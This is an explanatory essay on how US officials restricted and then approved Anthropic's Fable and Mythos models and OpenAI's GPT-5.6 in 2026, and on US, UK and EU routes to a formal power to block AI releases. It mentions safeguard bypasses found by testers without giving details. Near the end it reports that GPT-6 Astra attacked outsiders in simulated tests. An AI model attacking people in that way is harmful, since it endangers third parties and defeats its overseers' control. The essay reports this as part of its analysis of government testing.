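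Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June that let named organisations have Mythos 5 without a licence. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In return, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releases of these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he did not define a breach.

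The government also had influence beyond its formal controls. After those controls ended, Anthropic was still consulting officials about which of its partners could have Mythos 5.

### Is using a chatbot an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, usually in private, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to control sales of computer chips to China. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this case was the first known use of export controls against a particular advanced AI model.

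The law probably doesn't reach that far. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends Fable a question gets only an answer and never sees its weights or source code. In 2016 the department said that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service that these rules don't cover.

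Commerce could respond that letting people use a model gradually gives the technology away, because a foreign company can collect a huge number of the model's answers and use them to train a copy, a process called distillation. The essay replies that engineers can sometimes work backwards from an ordinary finished program to its source code, but the rules still exclude finished programs from this kind of export. If that risk doesn't count as a release, distillation probably shouldn't either.

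The letter was also weak because it barred all foreign nationals, while the rule it cited is about military intelligence users in a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. The order therefore applied, for example, to a British nurse using Fable to plan a holiday.

A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether the order was lawful. This uncertainty may not weaken the government much. A company with 90 minutes to respond, and criminal penalties if it guesses wrong about the law, will obey before challenging the order, so even an unlawful order could keep a model off the market for weeks.

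### The request to OpenAI

The White House asked OpenAI to limit the early release of GPT-5.6 but did not issue a legal order. Business Standard's *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6*, relaying an Axios report, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It calls this the first time the US government had tried to limit the rollout of such a model before its public release.

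OpenAI announced the limited release on 26 June, two weeks after Commerce had used its powers against Anthropic. A company that refused the request might reasonably have expected a similar letter. Neither side has called the request a threat, but given its timing, "voluntary" overstates how free OpenAI was to refuse.

Accounts differ on how much the government controlled which customers got access. OpenAI (2026) said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, cites a report of an internal memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer." The memo is probably more accurate, because Altman also complained publicly about the government "picking the customers."

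GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July. Quartz (2026) reports that the Trump administration approved the release first, in a process that involved the treasury secretary, the national cyber director and Lutnick. Altman said federal reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve, but he didn't say what the concerns were or what OpenAI changed.

### Did the US institute's tests matter?

The order against Anthropic followed Amazon's report and doesn't appear to have resulted from CAISI's tests. Government testers had already examined Fable. On the day of the order, Anthropic defended the model by saying that the US government, the UK institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours before launch trying to break the model's safeguards, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

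This presents government testing as a reason for trust much more clearly than Anthropic's 2024 launch posts, which mentioned it only briefly. It did not persuade the government. A customer who had taken the pre-launch tests as official clearance would have lost access to the product three days later.

CAISI played a larger part in Fable's return. Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon method in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards from before and after this change and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong."

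This would be among the most favourable verdicts from either institute on any model, but it is known only from Anthropic's account. Earlier that month, the White House had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Spencer Fane's analysis then repeated the verdict from Anthropic's announcement and added that CAISI had tested the safeguards "independently," which Anthropic had not said of these tests.

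The verdict is also odd if it is accurate, because CAISI's researchers would have been praising the old safeguards along with the new ones, just after a gap in the old ones had led the government to pull the model. Most likely, "extraordinarily strong" means stronger than other companies' safeguards, but the officials who sent the letter wanted something closer to perfect, and their standard decided what happened.

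CAISI seems to have been involved with GPT-5.6 from the start. Quartz, citing earlier reports, says that CAISI evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. This is the closest public example of a launch waiting for a government test. But the White House asked for the delay so that agencies could test the model, and there is no sign that a bad result from CAISI prompted the request. CAISI's findings are still unpublished.

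### The August framework

President Trump had tried to make this process more regular with his executive order of 2 June. In May his administration had reportedly considered making pre-release reviews mandatory, but that plan never took effect. The signed order ruled out compulsory licensing (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*).

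The order instead set up a voluntary framework. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* reports that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design classified tests of hacking ability, set the score at which a model would become a "covered frontier model," and design a system through which developers could offer such models to the government early.

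The government would get up to 30 days with a model. A rejected draft from May allowed 90 days, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR, which compared the two texts, describes the 30 days as a wait before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so the public launch could come later still. News reports often describe it instead as a wait before public release.

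CAISI doesn't lead the testing. The Center for AI Safety reports that the order divided it among several security agencies, apparently because some officials wanted the traditional national security bodies in charge. So "tested by the government" may increasingly mean tested by the NSA, whose results the public is even less likely to see than CAISI's.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official said in early August that the agencies had finished the framework on time. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House still had not released it, and it doesn't appear to have done so since. The public knows that the tests cover hacking and that developers can decline them, but not what the threshold is for a covered model, whether a model can fail, or what the government would do if one did. A developer could truthfully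 announce that its model had completed the federal testing process, and its customers would have no way to find out what that meant.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the president and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to build strong internal controls, hire outside auditors and set up an independent committee to supervise the internal teams. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech report on a later meeting about the accord, says the teams and auditors should be in place by the end of 2026 and the committee should first meet by 31 January 2027.

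Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no direct legal force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that it might gain some indirectly, because such promises can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct. For example, if a model caused serious harm, the victims' lawyers could argue that a careful company would have hired an auditor, as the signatories had promised to do. The same argument might apply to companies that never signed.

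The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October, coordinates federal policy under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force began by telling developers to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." But nobody has pointed to a law that lets the Force punish a company for failing to report an incident or block a model's release. It could presumably ask departments with legal powers, such as Commerce, to act.

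On 4 November its vice chair, Emil Michael, promised to publish within a week or two a list of the laws that already apply to AI developers. Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports that he wants Americans to "have confidence that these companies are going to do the right thing," and that he thinks Congress might otherwise pass a law that "could kill the industry." The British government has also presented its institute as a way to raise confidence in AI, but Michael went further and presented public confidence as a way to avoid regulation. That gives people a reason to ask whether the confidence is deserved.

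### Does the next release look like permission?

Before June 2026, the government had never stopped an American model, so people who saw a new one on sale could infer nothing about what the government thought of it. Now that officials have pulled Fable and held back GPT-5.6, people may infer that they would have stopped the new model too if they had found something wrong with it.

Officials have encouraged this reading. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that when the controls on Fable ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. According to Business Standard, he had also wanted the relevant agencies to test and approve GPT-5.6 before its wider release. Lutnick's statement about Fable goes beyond implied endorsement, because a cabinet secretary publicly said that the government had approved a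 commercial AI model. His department's testing institute had signed a disclaimer in 2024 against reading its results that way.

The main argument against reading these events as safety approvals is that the government used laws and pressure meant for other purposes. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreign adversaries. The order against Anthropic would have let all Americans, even reckless or criminal ones, keep using Fable, so it can't have been a finding that the model was too dangerous for the public. When Commerce relaxed the order, it said it had assessed "diversion risks," meaning the risk that the model would reach the wrong people. Officials can be satisfied about that risk without having judged whether Fable gives sound medical advice or treats job applicants fairly.

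Politics may have mattered too. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Spencer Fane noticed that Lutnick addressed his letter of 30 June to the company's chief compute officer instead of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the administration had targeted. This is slight evidence, but outsiders have little else to judge by because the process has no published criteria. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that favours AI safety rules, called the process "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless."

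The argument is right about the law but understates how much the two episodes came to resemble safety reviews. The complaint about Fable was that its safeguards had failed, and government testers examined the better safeguard introduced in response. Reviewers of GPT-5.6 raised concerns that OpenAI had to resolve before release. A customer who hears about this has some reason to think the government checked the models for something.

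Customers should still take only a little comfort from a government veto. As the earlier probability example shows, a veto is informative only if officials block unsafe models much more often than safe ones. Two interventions are too few to show that they do. If Anthropic's comparison was accurate, the government pulled one model for a fault while leaving on sale several others that could produce the same results. Even a perfectly consistent government would have been checking for little besides hacking ability.

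The inference is even weaker for British customers. In June their government could not block an American model or keep one available once the US government had objected. The White House later asked developers to withhold new models from the UK institute, which shows that the US government could also limit what the British government learned.

### Routes to a formal power

Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Three governments could create or use such a power, and they are at very different stages.

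In the United States, the House Science Committee's bill to write the institute into law would not let it stop a launch, because the bill would leave the institute's powers to a study. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most powerful systems to take part in tests run by the Department of Energy, and would bar them from releasing a system if they didn't. The fine would be at least $1 million a day. But a developer that cooperated fully could still launch a system that got terrible results.

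Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless it passes them first. The next Congress may be more willing to act. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin reports that the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that several Republican senators also want AI legislation. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to avoid a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin expects faster progress on narrower measures, such as protecting models from theft.

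The British route is the least developed. Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. No bill has followed. If ministers kept to Kyle's plan, developers would have to let the institute test their models. That would in theory have solved the Mythos 5.1 problem, but the institute still couldn't refuse a release.

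Britain's nearest existing power is in the Online Safety Act, which lets the media regulator, Ofcom, ask a court to block a service that breaks its duties on illegal or harmful content. This power covers some AI services, but lawmakers designed it for things like abusive images, and it would be a poor fit for a model that was dangerously good at hacking.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

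Developers don't need the Commission's permission to launch, so its powers are not a licensing system. The Commission also can't do much about a model that its developer never offers in Europe. European testers could not have used these powers to stop Anthropic releasing Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States.

| Route | What the government could stop | What a customer could infer from a launch |
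|---|---|---|
| US export controls, in force | Use by foreign nationals, and in practice everybody's if the developer can't tell them apart | Officials had no national security objection strong enough to act on |
| House Science Committee bill | Nothing, unless Congress later adds powers | Nothing new |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Releases by developers that refuse testing | The developer cooperated |
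| British bill on Kyle's plan | Probably nothing, though testing would be compulsory | The developer cooperated |
| EU AI Act, in force | Continued sale in Europe of a model that poses a serious risk | The Commission has not acted so far |

### Would a licence solve the problem?

A licensing system would require developers to get official permission before every launch. None of the routes in the table would create such a system. If one existed, the government's endorsement would be explicit, and developers could advertise it honestly.

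Customers could still misread what the approval covered, much as some patients and pharmacists misread drug approval. A hospital might see "licensed by the US government" and assume that someone had checked the model's medical advice, when the agency had tested only whether the model could help with cyber-attacks and biological weapons. An agency could reduce this confusion by requiring developers to state what the tests covered wherever they mention the licence.

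Compulsory testing without a pass mark could make the problem worse. "Tested as required by federal law" sounds more like a clearance than "we invited the government to test our model," but a customer would learn less from it, because even careless developers would have to take part. Both the Senate bill and Kyle's plan would have this effect unless they required the testers to publish their findings.

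A power to recall models, like the Commission's, looks less like government approval. Nobody has to sign off on the model, so the government makes no promise at launch. But people may be using a dangerous model before the government acts, and a recall can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

A licence would also change how testers behave. In September 2026, the UK institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had attacked outsiders in simulations. If the institute had licensed Astra four weeks earlier, it might have been slower to publish, because it would have been criticising its own decision.
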